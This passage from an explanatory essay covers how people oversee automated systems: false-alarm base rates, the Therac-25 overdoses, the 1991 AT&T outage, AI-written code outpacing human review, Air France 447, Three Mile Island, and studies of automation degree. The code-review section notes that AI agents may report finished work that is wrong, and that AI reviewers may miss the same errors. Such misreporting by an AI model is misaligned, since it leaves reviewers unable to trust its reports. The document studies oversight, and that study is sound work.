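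| Change to the example | Failures per 10,000 hours | Proportion caught | False alarms per 10,000 hours | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99% | 10 | 9.0% |
| The alarm catches every failure | 1 | 100% | 10 | 9.1% |
| The alarm gives a tenth as many false alarms | 1 | 99% | 1 | 49.7% |
| The system fails a tenth as often | 0.1 | 99% | 10 | 1.0% |

Reducing false alarms makes an alarm much more believable, while catching the last 1% of failures makes almost no difference. As a system becomes more reliable, each alarm is less likely to be real unless the alarm also improves. Bainbridge makes a similar argument about training, that the most reliable systems leave their operators the least prepared.

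An alarm that is right 9% of the time is still informative, because it raises the chance of a failure in a given hour from 1 in 10,000 to 9%, about a 900-fold increase. Checking is worthwhile if missing a failure would be more than about 11 times as bad as having to check. Reactors and airliners easily meet that condition, so their operators ought to respond to alarms even though most will be false.

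People learn from the alarms they hear, which is a problem when most of them are false. A person who works with this alarm for 2,000 hours a year will hear it about twice a year, and it will be real about once in five years. If a control room has 100 such alarms, one will sound about every nine hours, and roughly ten out of eleven will be false. A serious failure may also set off many alarms at once, which creates the separate problem of diagnosing the failure.

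False alarms do not immediately make people careless. In a study by Kerstholt and Passenier (2000), reviewed by Gawron, 39 maritime students dealt with disturbances on a simulated ship, some of which were false alarms. The false alarms made the students check the ship's systems more often, but the students also took longer to solve the real problems. The experiment was too short to show the effects of years of false alarms.

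### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer patients with radiation, gave massive overdoses to six people in the United States and Canada between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how its operators had become used to error messages. The machine often stopped during treatment, usually for reasons that did not endanger the patient, and after many of these stops the operator could resume by pressing a single key.

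In July 1985, a radiation therapy machine in Hamilton, Ontario, gave a patient a severe overdose while its display showed that the patient had received no dose. The machine stopped after five seconds with an error message. The operator pressed the key to proceed, as was normal, and it stopped again in the same way. After four such attempts, the machine suspended the treatment. A hospital technician checked it and found nothing wrong, which was also normal.

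In March 1986, at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and a display showing that the patient had received much less radiation than planned. The machine had actually overdosed the patient, and when the operator resumed treatment, it fired again. One Therac-25 operator later testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions, and that her training had led her to believe the machine's many safety mechanisms made an overdose virtually impossible.

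As the base-rate calculation predicts, the operators had learned that the messages almost never meant danger. The messages were not strictly false alarms, because something had usually gone wrong. The machine's design made the rare dangerous ones harder to recognise. Messages for trivial and lethal faults looked alike, the number 54 was no use to an operator, and the display showed too little radiation when the patient had received far too much. Even a more suspicious operator might have continued. Restarting was dangerous, but it was also the easiest response because it took only one key.

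In April 1986, ten months after the first overdose, the same thing happened to a second patient in Tyler. The hospital's physicist and the operator refused to treat the message as routine, and they found the fault by working together until they could make the message appear at will. The manufacturer had suspected a faulty switch after the Hamilton overdose and modified the machine, but it later told hospitals in Yakima, Washington, and in Tyler that the machine could not have overdosed their patients.

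### Failures that a backup hides

A system may keep working after its main equipment fails because a backup has taken over. On 17 September 1991, an AT&T telephone switching centre in Lower Manhattan lost its main power at about ten in the morning, and batteries took over automatically. According to AT&T's first account, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Phone Failure Prompts Calls for Regulations*, operators found out that the centre was on batteries only at 4:30 that afternoon, when they tried to switch it back to the public electricity supply. The batteries ran out before anyone could fix the fault.

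The centre had been due to run on its own generators that day because the electricity company had asked it to reduce demand. Accounts differ on what broke. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone companies, found that the generator had failed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Ordered to Doublecheck Faulty Systems* (1991). AT&T first said that a faulty rectifier, a device that converts the supply into the direct current the telephone equipment used, had kept the generators from starting. According to Horn's *How one Manhattan power room took down FAA air traffic control* (2026), a blog post that draws on AT&T's later statements, the generators ran but a voltage spike tripped the rectifiers. In all three accounts, the batteries took over without the staff knowing.

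The system had not yet failed by the functional definition, because callers could still make calls. But the centre had lost main power and was running on batteries. Six hours of battery power gives people time to make repairs only if they know the batteries are running down. An alarm that checked whether calls were getting through would not have sounded until calls were already failing. The staff needed an alarm that reported the loss of main power, and the centre had several.

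None of the alarms reached anyone. The FCC's report described the alarm equipment as dated, badly placed and in a state of "general neglect and disrepair". Everyone who normally watched the alarms was at a training session on a new alarm system, and installing it had apparently disabled much of the old one. Horn, citing AT&T's account, adds that one warning lamp had burned out, that a second alarm, which nobody had checked since June 1990, was missing a metal strap from its circuit, and that someone had clamped a bell so that it rang too quietly to hear.

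Bainbridge had asked who would notice when an alarm stopped working. In the circuit with the missing strap, current flowed only during a fault, so a broken circuit looked the same as a healthy power supply. An engineer can reverse this by keeping current flowing while everything is well and sounding the alarm when it stops. A broken wire then sets off the alarm, though this design also causes some extra false alarms. Regular tests can reveal a broken alarm more cheaply, provided people carry them out. A test just before the switch to the generators could have revealed the problems with the lamp, the strap and the bell.

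The outage blocked about 5 million calls and cut 80% of the telephone circuits of the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs air traffic control, according to the newspaper's report of the FCC's findings. *Interruptions of Telephone Service* (1993), a fact sheet from Congress's auditors, the GAO, lists 1,174 cancelled or delayed flights, 85,000 affected passengers and more than seven hours before full service returned. AT&T blamed its employees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Tells FCC of Its Plan to Avoid Outages in Future*, while the FCC found failures in the power equipment, the alarms and the management. The FCC's finding is more useful for preventing a repeat, because the alarm bell was clamped and even a more attentive employee could not have heard it.

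### Work that looks finished

An aircraft eventually drifts after its autopilot stops, and telephones go dead when their batteries run out. But when an AI agent writes a program that does the wrong thing, the code may still run and read well, and the agent may report that it has finished. Someone then has to check the work to find the failure.

Software companies do much of this checking through code review, in which a colleague reads a developer's proposed changes, called a pull request, before they are merged into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this process at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April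 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The table shows how review changed.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
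| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated review by AI | About 19% | About 84% |

Percentages understate the growth in code that goes without human review, because the number of pull requests also grew. If the first column describes the same months as the starting volume, then for every 100 pull requests in early 2025, 11 had no human review and 39 had a written comment. By the end there were about 310, of which about 99 had no human review and about 65 had a comment. Reviewers were commenting on more pull requests than before, but the number with no human review had grown about ninefold.

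The evidence fits overload among the reviewers better than complacency. The median reviewer kept writing about three commented reviews a month while their approvals without comment roughly doubled, as one would expect if the time for careful reading was fixed. He and colleagues compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. The AI-written ones drew about 9% more human comments after the goal was set and were about as likely to get a human review. Company policy also caused some of the change. Late in the study, the company began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so some code had no human reader by design. A reviewer may also approve without comment after reading carefully and finding nothing wrong.

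The study did not find a drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written pull request merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than a new feature. The researchers treat this as evidence against a sudden decline, but say their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability. The measures are also a problematic way to judge review, because developers undo or fix a change only after someone notices that it is wrong. If fewer people are looking, errors may take longer to surface, and the figures can stay flat for a while even if errors are increasing. A fairer test would plant known errors in pull requests and count how many the reviewers catch, as the simulator studies did with engine faults.

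The company was also unusual in that it put no limit on spending on AI tools and had many new code repositories. He and colleagues describe its gains in output as closer to an upper bound than an average. Reviewers may be under less strain at companies where AI adds less code.

Automated review can alert human reviewers to problems, but like other alarms, it can be ignored. Bots wrote about half of all the comments on the company's pull requests. If most of those comments are trivial, developers may learn to dismiss them, as the Therac-25's operators dismissed error messages. In their study, He and colleagues did not measure how many of the comments were useful, and they note that researchers have only begun to evaluate automated reviewers. An AI reviewer may also miss the same errors as the AI that wrote the code, in which case its approval adds little.

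He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, decide in advance which changes can go without human review, and track the code that people no longer read. The last recommendation addresses the problem at the Manhattan switching centre, where nobody knew that the margin was shrinking. Reviewers' tasks may matter as well as their time. In a second experiment, Kerstholt and Passenier gave 30 maritime students one of two computer aids for diagnosing faults on a ship. One required them to enter readings from the affected systems, and the other made the diagnosis itself. The two aids gave the same advice, but students took more wrong actions with the fully automatic one. A review tool that asks a developer to state what a change should do, or to supply a test case, might similarly keep them checking, though diagnosing faults on a ship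 is very different from reviewing code.

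## Surprise and working out what is wrong

People who notice a failure still have to work out what has failed, often while the situation gets worse. An alarm may shock them, and the readings may make no sense. Landman (2019), in *Managing startle and surprise in the cockpit*, treats these as separate problems, using a model that she and her colleagues published in 2017. Startle is a fast defensive response to something that seems threatening, such as a bang or a lurch. Surprise is the reaction to an observation that does not fit what a person believes is happening.

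The startle reflex usually comes within a tenth of a second and includes blinking and raised shoulders (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026, *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*). If the threat persists, a longer stress response follows. Surprise can occur without any of this, for example when a pilot puzzles over a fuel gauge that is falling slightly too fast. A pilot may also jump at a lightning strike in a forecast storm without being puzzled.

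Pilots seem to report surprise far more often than startle. Between 1994 and 2013, the Aviation Safety Reporting System received 902 reports of surprise and 134 of startle, according to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context*. Only 37% of the startle incidents involved an intense stimulus such as a loud noise, so many pilots probably used "startled" to mean "surprised".

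### How a wrong picture persists

Landman calls a person's working picture of a situation a frame. It comes from earlier experience and links separate readings into one explanation, with expectations about what will happen next and what to do about it. A frame saves effort by directing attention to the readings that matter. It also affects how people interpret what they see, which is a problem when the frame is wrong.

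People easily miss faint signals of something they consider unlikely, so a reading that contradicts their frame has to be conspicuous for them to notice it. They may then decide they misread the instrument, or add a detail to the frame that explains the reading. They only have to replace the frame, which Landman calls reframing, if neither works. They tend to put off reframing because it takes the most effort.

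People also need a new frame to replace the old one. Someone who has practised a failure in many forms can recognise it from a few clues, but someone who has met it once in a classroom may think of a more familiar danger first. Stress makes this worse by reducing working memory and making it harder to switch attention, so people struggle to compare two explanations. It also draws their attention to whatever is loudest or brightest and makes them prefer simple, familiar answers. If people abandon the old frame without finding a new one, they respond to each signal separately, without a plan.

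Landman applies this to Flash Airlines Flight 604, which crashed in 2004. The captain had begun a long climbing turn to the left, but the aircraft gradually rolled to the right, too slowly for him to feel. When the first officer told him they were turning right, he sounded surprised and seemed to accept it, but then rolled the aircraft further right. He may have read his instruments as though the aircraft were still banking left. Some parties to the investigation did not rule out other causes.

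### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Searchers recovered its recorders nearly two years later, and the French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in 2012.

The captain had gone to rest about ten minutes before the trouble began, leaving two copilots in charge. The pilot flying had 2,936 hours of flight time. The pilot monitoring him had 6,547 and was also a manager at the airline's operations centre.

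At 2:10:05, ice crystals blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure the air pressure used to calculate the aircraft's speed. When the computers detected that its speed readings disagreed, the autopilot and automatic thrust control switched off. An alarm signalled that the autopilot had disconnected, but the loss of the speed readings was much less conspicuous, so the crew knew that they had to fly by hand but not why.

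The pilot flying took the controls and raised the nose abruptly, and far too much for an aircraft at 35,000 feet. A stall warning sounded briefly, and his colleague asked, "What is that?" About ten seconds after the disconnection, both pilots remarked that they had lost their speed readings. They had correctly identified the problem, but neither called for the airline's procedure for unreliable speed. Both had practised it in a simulator within the previous six months, in an exercise that produced no warning messages. In the aircraft, messages appeared in quick succession, all about consequences of the fault and none about the unreliable speeds themselves.

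The monitoring pilot read some of them out, saw that the aircraft was climbing and asked his colleague several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb, which was slowing the aircraft. At 2:10:51 the stall warning sounded again and continued for 54 seconds. To recover from a stall, a pilot has to lower the nose so that the wings meet the air at a smaller angle. The pilot flying instead set full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall. By then, all three speed displays were working again.

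The captain returned at about 2:11:42. By then the measured airspeeds had dropped below 60 knots, which the computers treated as invalid, and the stall warning had stopped. When the pilot flying later lowered the nose, the speeds became valid and the warning started again. Lowering the nose was the correct action, so anyone diagnosing the problem by what silenced the alarm would have drawn the wrong conclusion. None of the three pilots had mentioned the stall by the time the recording ended at 2:14:28, with the nose still 16 degrees up.

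### What the crew may have believed

The BEA attributed the first pull on the controls mainly to startle, emotional shock and a lack of practice flying by hand at high altitude. The pilot may also have been trying to regain height, because the blocked probes had made the displayed altitude drop by about 300 feet.

The BEA could not establish why the pilot kept pulling back on the stick. He may have been concentrating on stopping the aircraft's rolling, which he was countering with large sideways movements of the stick. Before the failure he had wanted to climb, and he may have carried on with that plan without quite deciding to. The aircraft was also near the edge of the cloud, and he may have been drawn towards clear sky. The BEA did find reasonable grounds to rule out a badly adjusted seat.

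After the second stall warning, the pilot flying may have thought the aircraft was going too fast. He had reduced thrust seconds before the warning. Later he said he had the impression that they "have speed", moved the thrust levers to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. The stall was shaking the aircraft, and many pilots wrongly associate such shaking with excessive speed. One message on the screen gave a maximum speed but no minimum. However, he also set maximum thrust when the warning began, which makes sense as a response to a stall but not to excessive speed.

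Landman thinks the pilot wrongly framed the situation as an overspeed and that stress kept him from changing that frame. His contradictory actions fit equally well with having no settled frame. Her model allows for both explanations, so this accident cannot test it. She also chose her cases because they seemed to illustrate the model.

The pilots may not have registered the stall warning, because another alert had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before it, or they may have heard it and not believed it. In the earlier speed-loss incidents that the BEA studied, nearly all the crews who heard a stall warning thought it surprising and irrelevant. Those crews did not lose their aircraft, so disbelief alone does not explain the accident, and the long climb also needs explaining.

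The recorders show what the pilots said and how they moved the controls, but not what they looked at or understood. They also did not store the speed shown on the right-hand display, the one in front of the pilot flying. AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the BEA's sequence of causes, which began with the inconsistent speeds and went on to "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path". The recorded data support that sequence well, but any account of why the pilots made those inputs is an inference.

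### Alarm floods

The Air France crew had too little information about the cause of their problem. So did the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear station in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, who also had far more alarms.

After the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped, a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure in the reactor's cooling system. It should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open. A light in the control room went out when the electrical signal holding the valve open stopped, and the operators concluded that the valve had closed. The light showed only whether that signal was on, not the valve's position. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

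The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident, chaired by John Kemeny, reported in 1979 that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and that the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. A gauge showed a high water level in the tank that regulates the system's pressure, so the operators wrongly thought the system held too much water and cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the water it had lost. The pipe beyond the relief valve was hot, which should have suggested a leak. But a valve there had been leaking for weeks and the pipe was usually hot, so the reading fitted what they already believed. The commission concluded that the accident would have been minor if the emergency cooling had stayed on.

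A supervisor who had come in for the next shift had a backup valve closed at about 6:20 that morning, which stopped the leak. Unlike the operators already on duty, he had not spent two hours believing that the relief valve was shut. The Air France captain also arrived after the trouble began, but he had less than three minutes to work out what was wrong, and the warnings kept stopping and starting.

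Industrial guidance gives rough limits on how many alarms one operator can handle, the best known of which are in Publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association.

| Alarms reaching one operator | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Normal running, fewer than one every 10 minutes | Very likely to be acceptable |
| Normal running, one every 5 minutes | Manageable |
| Normal running, one every 2 minutes | Likely to be too demanding |
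| Normal running, more than one a minute | Very likely to be unacceptable |
| Fewer than 10 in the 10 minutes after a major upset | Should be manageable |
| 20 to 100 in the 10 minutes after a major upset | Hard to cope with |
| More than 100 in the 10 minutes after a major upset | Excessive, and likely to make operators stop using the alarms |

ISA-18.2, an American standard, uses similar averages and treats more than ten alarms in ten minutes as a flood. These are rules of thumb, and even ten alarms may be too many if several need complicated responses. The alarm rate at Three Mile Island passed the highest limit in the table within minutes.

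Designers can reduce a flood of alarms by suppressing those that follow automatically from another, such as a low-flow alarm on a pump that has already stopped, and by ranking the rest. This works only if they have predicted which alarms go together, because a badly chosen rule can hide the one clue that matters. Suppression would not have been enough for the Air France crew, because their aircraft had no message for the cause, and hiding every message about a consequence would have left the screen empty. The computers had already rejected the speed readings, so a message reporting this was technically possible.

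### Mode confusion

Many automatic systems have several modes and respond differently to the same conditions or commands in each one. Mode confusion occurs when a person believes the system is in one mode but it is in another. The person can read every instrument correctly and still misjudge what the system will do next.

Landman describes a Boeing 737 that began to climb while approaching Brisbane at night in 2013, because someone had earlier selected an autopilot mode by mistake. The crew noticed quickly and disconnected the autopilot. Later the aircraft began to bank left, because the rudder was slightly deflected and the autopilot was no longer compensating. The crew assumed that the autopilot was causing this too, because that explanation had just been right and was the easiest to recall. They took 80 seconds to realise that the autopilot was off.

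The crew of Air France 447 may have missed at least two mode changes. The flight director, which displays crossbars showing the pilot where to point the nose, disappeared when the airspeed readings failed. It later came back on its own in a mode that aimed for a climb of 1,400 feet per minute instead of the original altitude. The only sign of the change was a label that neither pilot read out. The pilot flying may have followed the bars believing they would keep him at his cruising level. The BEA questioned whether the bars should reappear automatically, since the autopilot and automatic thrust come back only when a pilot presses a button.

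The flight controls had also switched to a simpler mode, called alternate law, in which the computers no longer prevented a stall. Many pilots believed that this aircraft could not stall, which was true only in the normal mode. The monitoring pilot read out the change, but his colleague may not have taken in what it meant. Pilots need to know which mode the aircraft is in to judge a warning, because one that seems impossible in the normal mode may be urgent in another.

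### Surprise in the simulator

Experiments can separate surprise from other causes of error by giving pilots the same failure with and without warning. Landman describes a test in which 20 airline pilots refreshed their stall recovery training, then dealt with one expected stall and one unexpected one. The proportion who followed the recovery procedure was about 25% lower when the stall was unexpected. The procedure requires pilots to prioritise lowering the nose over levelling the wings, but none of the 20 did so, even when they expected the stall. Surprise therefore made performance worse but was not the only cause of errors.

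She also reviews a study by Schroeder and colleagues, who led pilots to expect a different event and then produced a stall on the final approach to landing. Although the pilots had practised the recovery many times, 78% made errors. The study did not include an expected stall for comparison, so we cannot tell how many errors surprise caused. In another study, Martin and colleagues had pilots abandon a landing, once normally and once after a fire alarm and a loud explosion. A third of the pilots started the manoeuvre late after the noise, even though the noise did not require them to change their plan.

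Landman's own experiments on bank angle give the best evidence that a wrong frame can cause errors without panic. She misled non-pilots about which way an aircraft was banking, then asked them to level it using the artificial horizon, which shows its pitch and bank. Some turned the wrong way. They responded too quickly for shock to have overwhelmed them, so their expectations had probably made them misread the instrument.

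In a more recent study, Chen and colleagues found more effect from startle than from surprise. They had 26 professional pilots fly eight scenarios in a moving simulator while pressing a button once for each odd number they heard and twice for each even one. The pilots afterwards rated their startle and surprise from 1 to 5. Each extra point of startle was associated with a response 49 milliseconds slower. Surprise had no detectable effect once the researchers controlled for startle and for differences between pilots and scenarios.

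These effects are small compared with the differences between the scenarios. After the same adjustments, responses were 257 milliseconds slower during an engine failure than during a normal take-off. The lightning strike was the most startling event, but the pilots' average delay was about the same as on a normal take-off. Controlling the aircraft seems to have taken more of their attention than the shock did.

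The study conflicts with Landman's model less than it may seem to, because pilots can press a button quickly without understanding the failure. The researchers measured responses for only 28 seconds after each event and suggest that their events may not have been complex enough to require much reframing. More experienced pilots slowed down less, with a correlation of about −0.6 between flying hours and delay.

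### A leak behind a computer fault

Some failures are hard to diagnose even without any shock. Man4Gen, a European research project, studied how airline crews move from monitoring reliable systems to taking full control when something unexpected happens. *Investigating Flight Crew Recovery Capabilities from System Failures* (Mohrmann, Lemmers and Stoop, 2014) reports a related experiment, run alongside the project, on the fuel system, which pilots rarely manage by hand.

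Twenty working A330 pilots, in ten crews, flew a simulated Atlantic crossing. One of the two fuel-management computers was out of service before departure, and the other failed during the flight. The aircraft was also leaking 1.5 kilograms of fuel a second. Because the crews already knew about the computer faults, they had a ready explanation for odd fuel readings. The scenario resembles the real leak on Air Transat Flight 236, which automatic fuel transfer had concealed.

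Each session lasted 50 to 75 minutes and ended when the crew announced where they would land. The researchers then calculated how much fuel would have been left.

| Measure | Best crew | Worst crew |
|---|---|---|
| Projected fuel on arrival | 4,470 kg | 500 kg short |
| Share of the fuel that could leak that did leak | 41% | 94% |
| Extra distance flown beyond the shortest diversion | 6% | 49% |

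The best and worst crews in one row may not be the same as in another. Crews with less fuel left tended to wait for further warnings, reset the computers repeatedly, or work through checklists hoping these would solve the problem, a habit Mohrmann and colleagues call checklist bias. Some steps changed the aircraft's configuration and made the leak harder to find. The more successful crews considered the worst case early, read ahead in the procedures, and compared what they expected with several sources of information.

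Ten crews are too few to show how common these habits are. The researchers classified the crews' behaviour before looking at the fuel results, which reduces bias, but they inferred causes by comparing crews ranked from best to worst. They found overreliance on automation and checklists more often among pilots with less experience on the A330, but could not attribute the differences between crews directly to experience or rank. The evidence is firmer that crews with the same qualification, facing the same failure, arrived with very different amounts of fuel and therefore very different safety margins.

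### Training for the unexpected

Bainbridge pointed out that trainers cannot simulate faults nobody has foreseen, and concluded that training should teach general strategies. Airline training often prepared pilots for specific, expected events instead. The BEA found that the Air France copilots had practised stalls only at low altitude, when they expected the warning and had already prepared their response.

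Landman tested less predictable training with two groups of ten pilots, who practised controlling an aircraft whose engines produced uneven thrust. One group practised in varied conditions, with exercises in a mixed order and little information beforehand. The other practised the same responses in constant conditions and always knew what would happen and what to do. In a new situation where the same skills would help, the pilots with varied training were more likely to use them and made more successful landings. The groups were small and the new problem was related to what they had practised, so the result does not show that varied training helps with every unfamiliar failure.

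Another approach is to teach a short routine for any surprise. Landman trained 12 pilots to use a four-step checklist: relax, call out the basic flight readings, describe the problem, and make a plan. Another 12 trained without it. In four startling and surprising test scenarios, the pilots with the checklist planned and made decisions better, but their immediate responses were worse, apparently because they tended to start the checklist too soon.

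That trade-off matters in a case like Air France 447, where the aircraft was beyond its safe flying limits within a minute. Calling out the nose angle and altitude might have made the crew notice the climb, but stopping to relax before controlling the aircraft could have used up time they did not have. The BEA expects pilots to stabilise the flight path before they diagnose anything, and a general routine would have to come after that.

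Pilots also have to be willing to use the method. One airline taught its pilots to respond to startle by slowly turning their head from the side window, across the instruments, to face their colleague. Very few did so in the simulator scenario that followed, and the pilots' feedback was poor. Landman notes that the trainers had explained and practised this method less thoroughly than the checklist, which may explain its failure as much as any flaw in the method. She suggests teaching a checklist in initial training and adding varied, unpredictable scenarios later, but nobody had tested either in routine airline training when she finished her thesis.

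## Whether more automation makes failures harder to handle

How much of a task designers automate may affect how well people cope when the automation fails. Bainbridge compared people who control a process with people who only watch it. Later researchers compared automated systems with each other to find out whether those that do more leave their supervisors worse off in a failure. Many of them believe they do, and call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

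### The claim and its proposed cause

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues state the claim that a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves the joint performance of person and machine and reduces the person's workload while the automation works as expected, but makes performance worse when it fails or makes an error. One of their examples is a system that helps surgeons find their way during an operation. A more automated version should usually make surgeons faster and more accurate, but harm their work more when it is wrong.

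As with Bainbridge's argument, the second part concerns only what happens once a failure has occurred, and more automation may still do less harm overall. Suppose a system fails on a proportion *q* of the occasions when people use it. Compared with a less automated version, it gains *g* each time it works and loses an extra *l* each time it fails. It is the better choice if

(1 − *q*)*g* > *ql*

If an automated system fails once in 1,000 uses, more automation is the worse choice only when the extra loss from a failure is more than 999 times the gain from each successful use. That is quite possible when the gain is a few seconds and the loss is a life. A designer therefore needs to know how large the gains and losses are, not just that they exist.

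The proposed cause of the extra loss is reduced situation awareness. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk to NASA, Wickens (2021) argues that higher degrees of automation reduce it in two ways. People look less at a process that a machine is handling, and they understand it less, partly because people remember what they have produced themselves better than what someone has shown them (the generation effect). For example, a controller who has chosen an aircraft's new course is more likely to remember it than one who has watched a computer choose it.

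Someone who has lost awareness of the situation or readiness to act is "out of the loop." Years without practice can have the same result, but experiments lasting a few hours cannot show this.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) ran the best-known laboratory test of whether more automation makes failures harder to handle. Participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends choices from stored rules. The five conditions ranged from no help to a program that decided alone. Those in between included a program that gave advice and one that acted unless the person objected. The expert system then failed, and participants had to decide for themselves.

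In an experiment by Endsley and Kiris, people who had worked under full automation were slower to decide after it failed than people who had been deciding by hand. The effect was smaller at intermediate levels of automation. Those under full automation had perceived the basic facts about as well as the others but understood them less well. Workload did not differ measurably between the conditions, so overload cannot explain the result. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from actively working out a decision to passively receiving one.

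### Eighteen experiments combined

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues published a meta-analysis that combined the results of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so the researchers converted the results to ranks. Within each experiment they ranked the conditions by degree of automation, with manual work at the bottom, and separately by how well people performed. They gave two conditions different performance ranks only if the difference in performance was statistically significant.

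They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation that compares the conditions two at a time:

τ = (*C* − *D*) / √(*P*(*P* − *T*))

Here *P* is the number of pairs, *C* is the number in which performance was better in the more automated condition, *D* is the number in which it was worse, and *T* is the number of ties. The result is 1 if every increase in automation improved performance, −1 if every increase made it worse, and 0 if there was no overall trend.

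Endsley and Kiris tested five conditions, which make ten pairs. If manual work did best, full automation did worst and the three conditions between them tied, then *D* is 7, *T* is 3 and τ is −0.84. The meta-analysis reports this value for their experiment, both for performance after the failure and for situation awareness.

The next table shows the averages across experiments and the number of experiments in which each measure rose or fell as the degree of automation increased.

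| Measure | Experiments | Rose | No clear trend | Fell | Average τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 | 0.509 |
| Performance after returning to manual control | 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | −0.337 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | 2 | 4 | 5 | −0.294 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | 2 | 4 | 6 | −0.242 |

A rank correlation measures how consistently one thing rises or falls with another, not by how much. An extra half-second and an extra minute receive the same rank if both differences are significant. The −0.337 therefore does not mean that performance fell by a third, and a designer cannot calculate the *g* and *l* they need from the averages. The method also counts a real difference as a tie if an experiment was too small to detect it, which pulls the averages towards zero and may hide part of the effect.

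The evidence that automation helps while it works is strong. The evidence that it makes failures harder to handle is weaker, because only half of the experiments measured what happened when people returned to manual control. The researchers tested each average only for an effect in the direction they had predicted, and obtained *p*-values of 0.03 for manual control and just under 0.05 for awareness. Testing for effects in either direction would double both values.

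In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning add that only four of the 18 experiments included participants who weren't students. Only one of those four, Metzger and Parasuraman's study of air traffic controllers, measured the return to manual control, and its correlation was zero.

The analysis gives even less support to the proposed mechanism, loss of awareness. Its measure of awareness included both tests of what people knew and errors that the researchers attributed to lost awareness, such as following wrong advice. Following wrong advice is itself a poor response to a failure, so the supposed cause partly overlaps with the effect it should explain. Wickens later called the link with awareness weak, though significant, and noted that correlation does not establish cause.

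### Choosing the action

Onnasch and colleagues also found that the trade-off was larger when automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. In six experiments that crossed this boundary, the average correlation rose to 0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for the return to manual control. They attributed this to the generation effect. A person who gets a diagnosis from a machine still has to decide what to do, and deciding keeps them aware of the situation.

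The meta-analysis found this pattern after the fact, from very little evidence. According to its table, only two of the six experiments measured the return to manual control, with correlations of −0.82 and −1, and members of the meta-analysis team had run both. The seven other experiments that measured it average about −0.17. The boundary may be real, but most of the overall negative effect comes from the two studies that support it.

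An experiment on a simulated robotic arm, which was included in the meta-analysis, helps show how the boundary might work. Wickens describes three conditions. Some participants steered the arm to a target unaided, avoiding a table and a no-go zone. Others followed an orange line on the screen that showed the recommended path. In the third condition, an autopilot followed the line for them. Participants practised for several hours and then completed six more trials, with correct guidance throughout.

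On the seventh trial, the guidance had the wrong coordinates and led the arm into the table, and the warning of nearby hazards also failed. People with the autopilot, who had done best on the earlier trials, now hit the table or entered the no-go zone more often. People with the line alone had gained something earlier and lost very little on this trial. They received the same wrong information as the autopilot users but still had to move the arm themselves.

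Onnasch and colleagues concluded that people should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions if a poor return to manual control would be a serious problem. They did not find a degree of automation below which the benefits came without drawbacks, and they doubted the common advice that a medium degree is best.

### Nuclear crews in a realistic simulator

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested whether more automation makes failures harder to handle. They studied licensed operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a nuclear plant's control room and processes. Each of eight crews worked under four degrees of automation, from manual procedures to versions in which a computer system that guided them through the procedures did progressively more.

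Each session began with a test of the plant's pressure relief system, which involved opening and closing 16 pilot valves over about half an hour. One pilot valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open, which stopped the automated procedure. The crew could solve this by closing a separate block valve. A disturbance in the plant and an automatic reactor shutdown then made the same stuck valve matter again while other problems were accumulating.

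The crews did not respond more slowly or perform worse with more automation, and their workload did not change measurably. Their situation awareness improved, contrary to the prediction. Jamieson and Skraaning advised designers to be cautious about applying findings from simple tasks to complex work.

Wickens and colleagues made five objections to this conclusion. Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall* (2020), and again when Endsley renewed the criticism in her commentary on their taxonomy of failures.

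Wickens and colleagues were among the critics who said that the valve had failed, not the automation. They argue that a system that helps people manage faults would naturally not make them worse at it, and that in a proper test the procedure system would disappear or recommend a wrong step. Endsley sides with Jamieson and Skraaning on this point because many real automation failures begin in the equipment that the automation controls. The event was a functional failure, since the procedure could not continue and the crew had to act. But the experiment does not show whether crews would catch a wrong instruction, the kind of failure that caused the robotic arm operators the most trouble.

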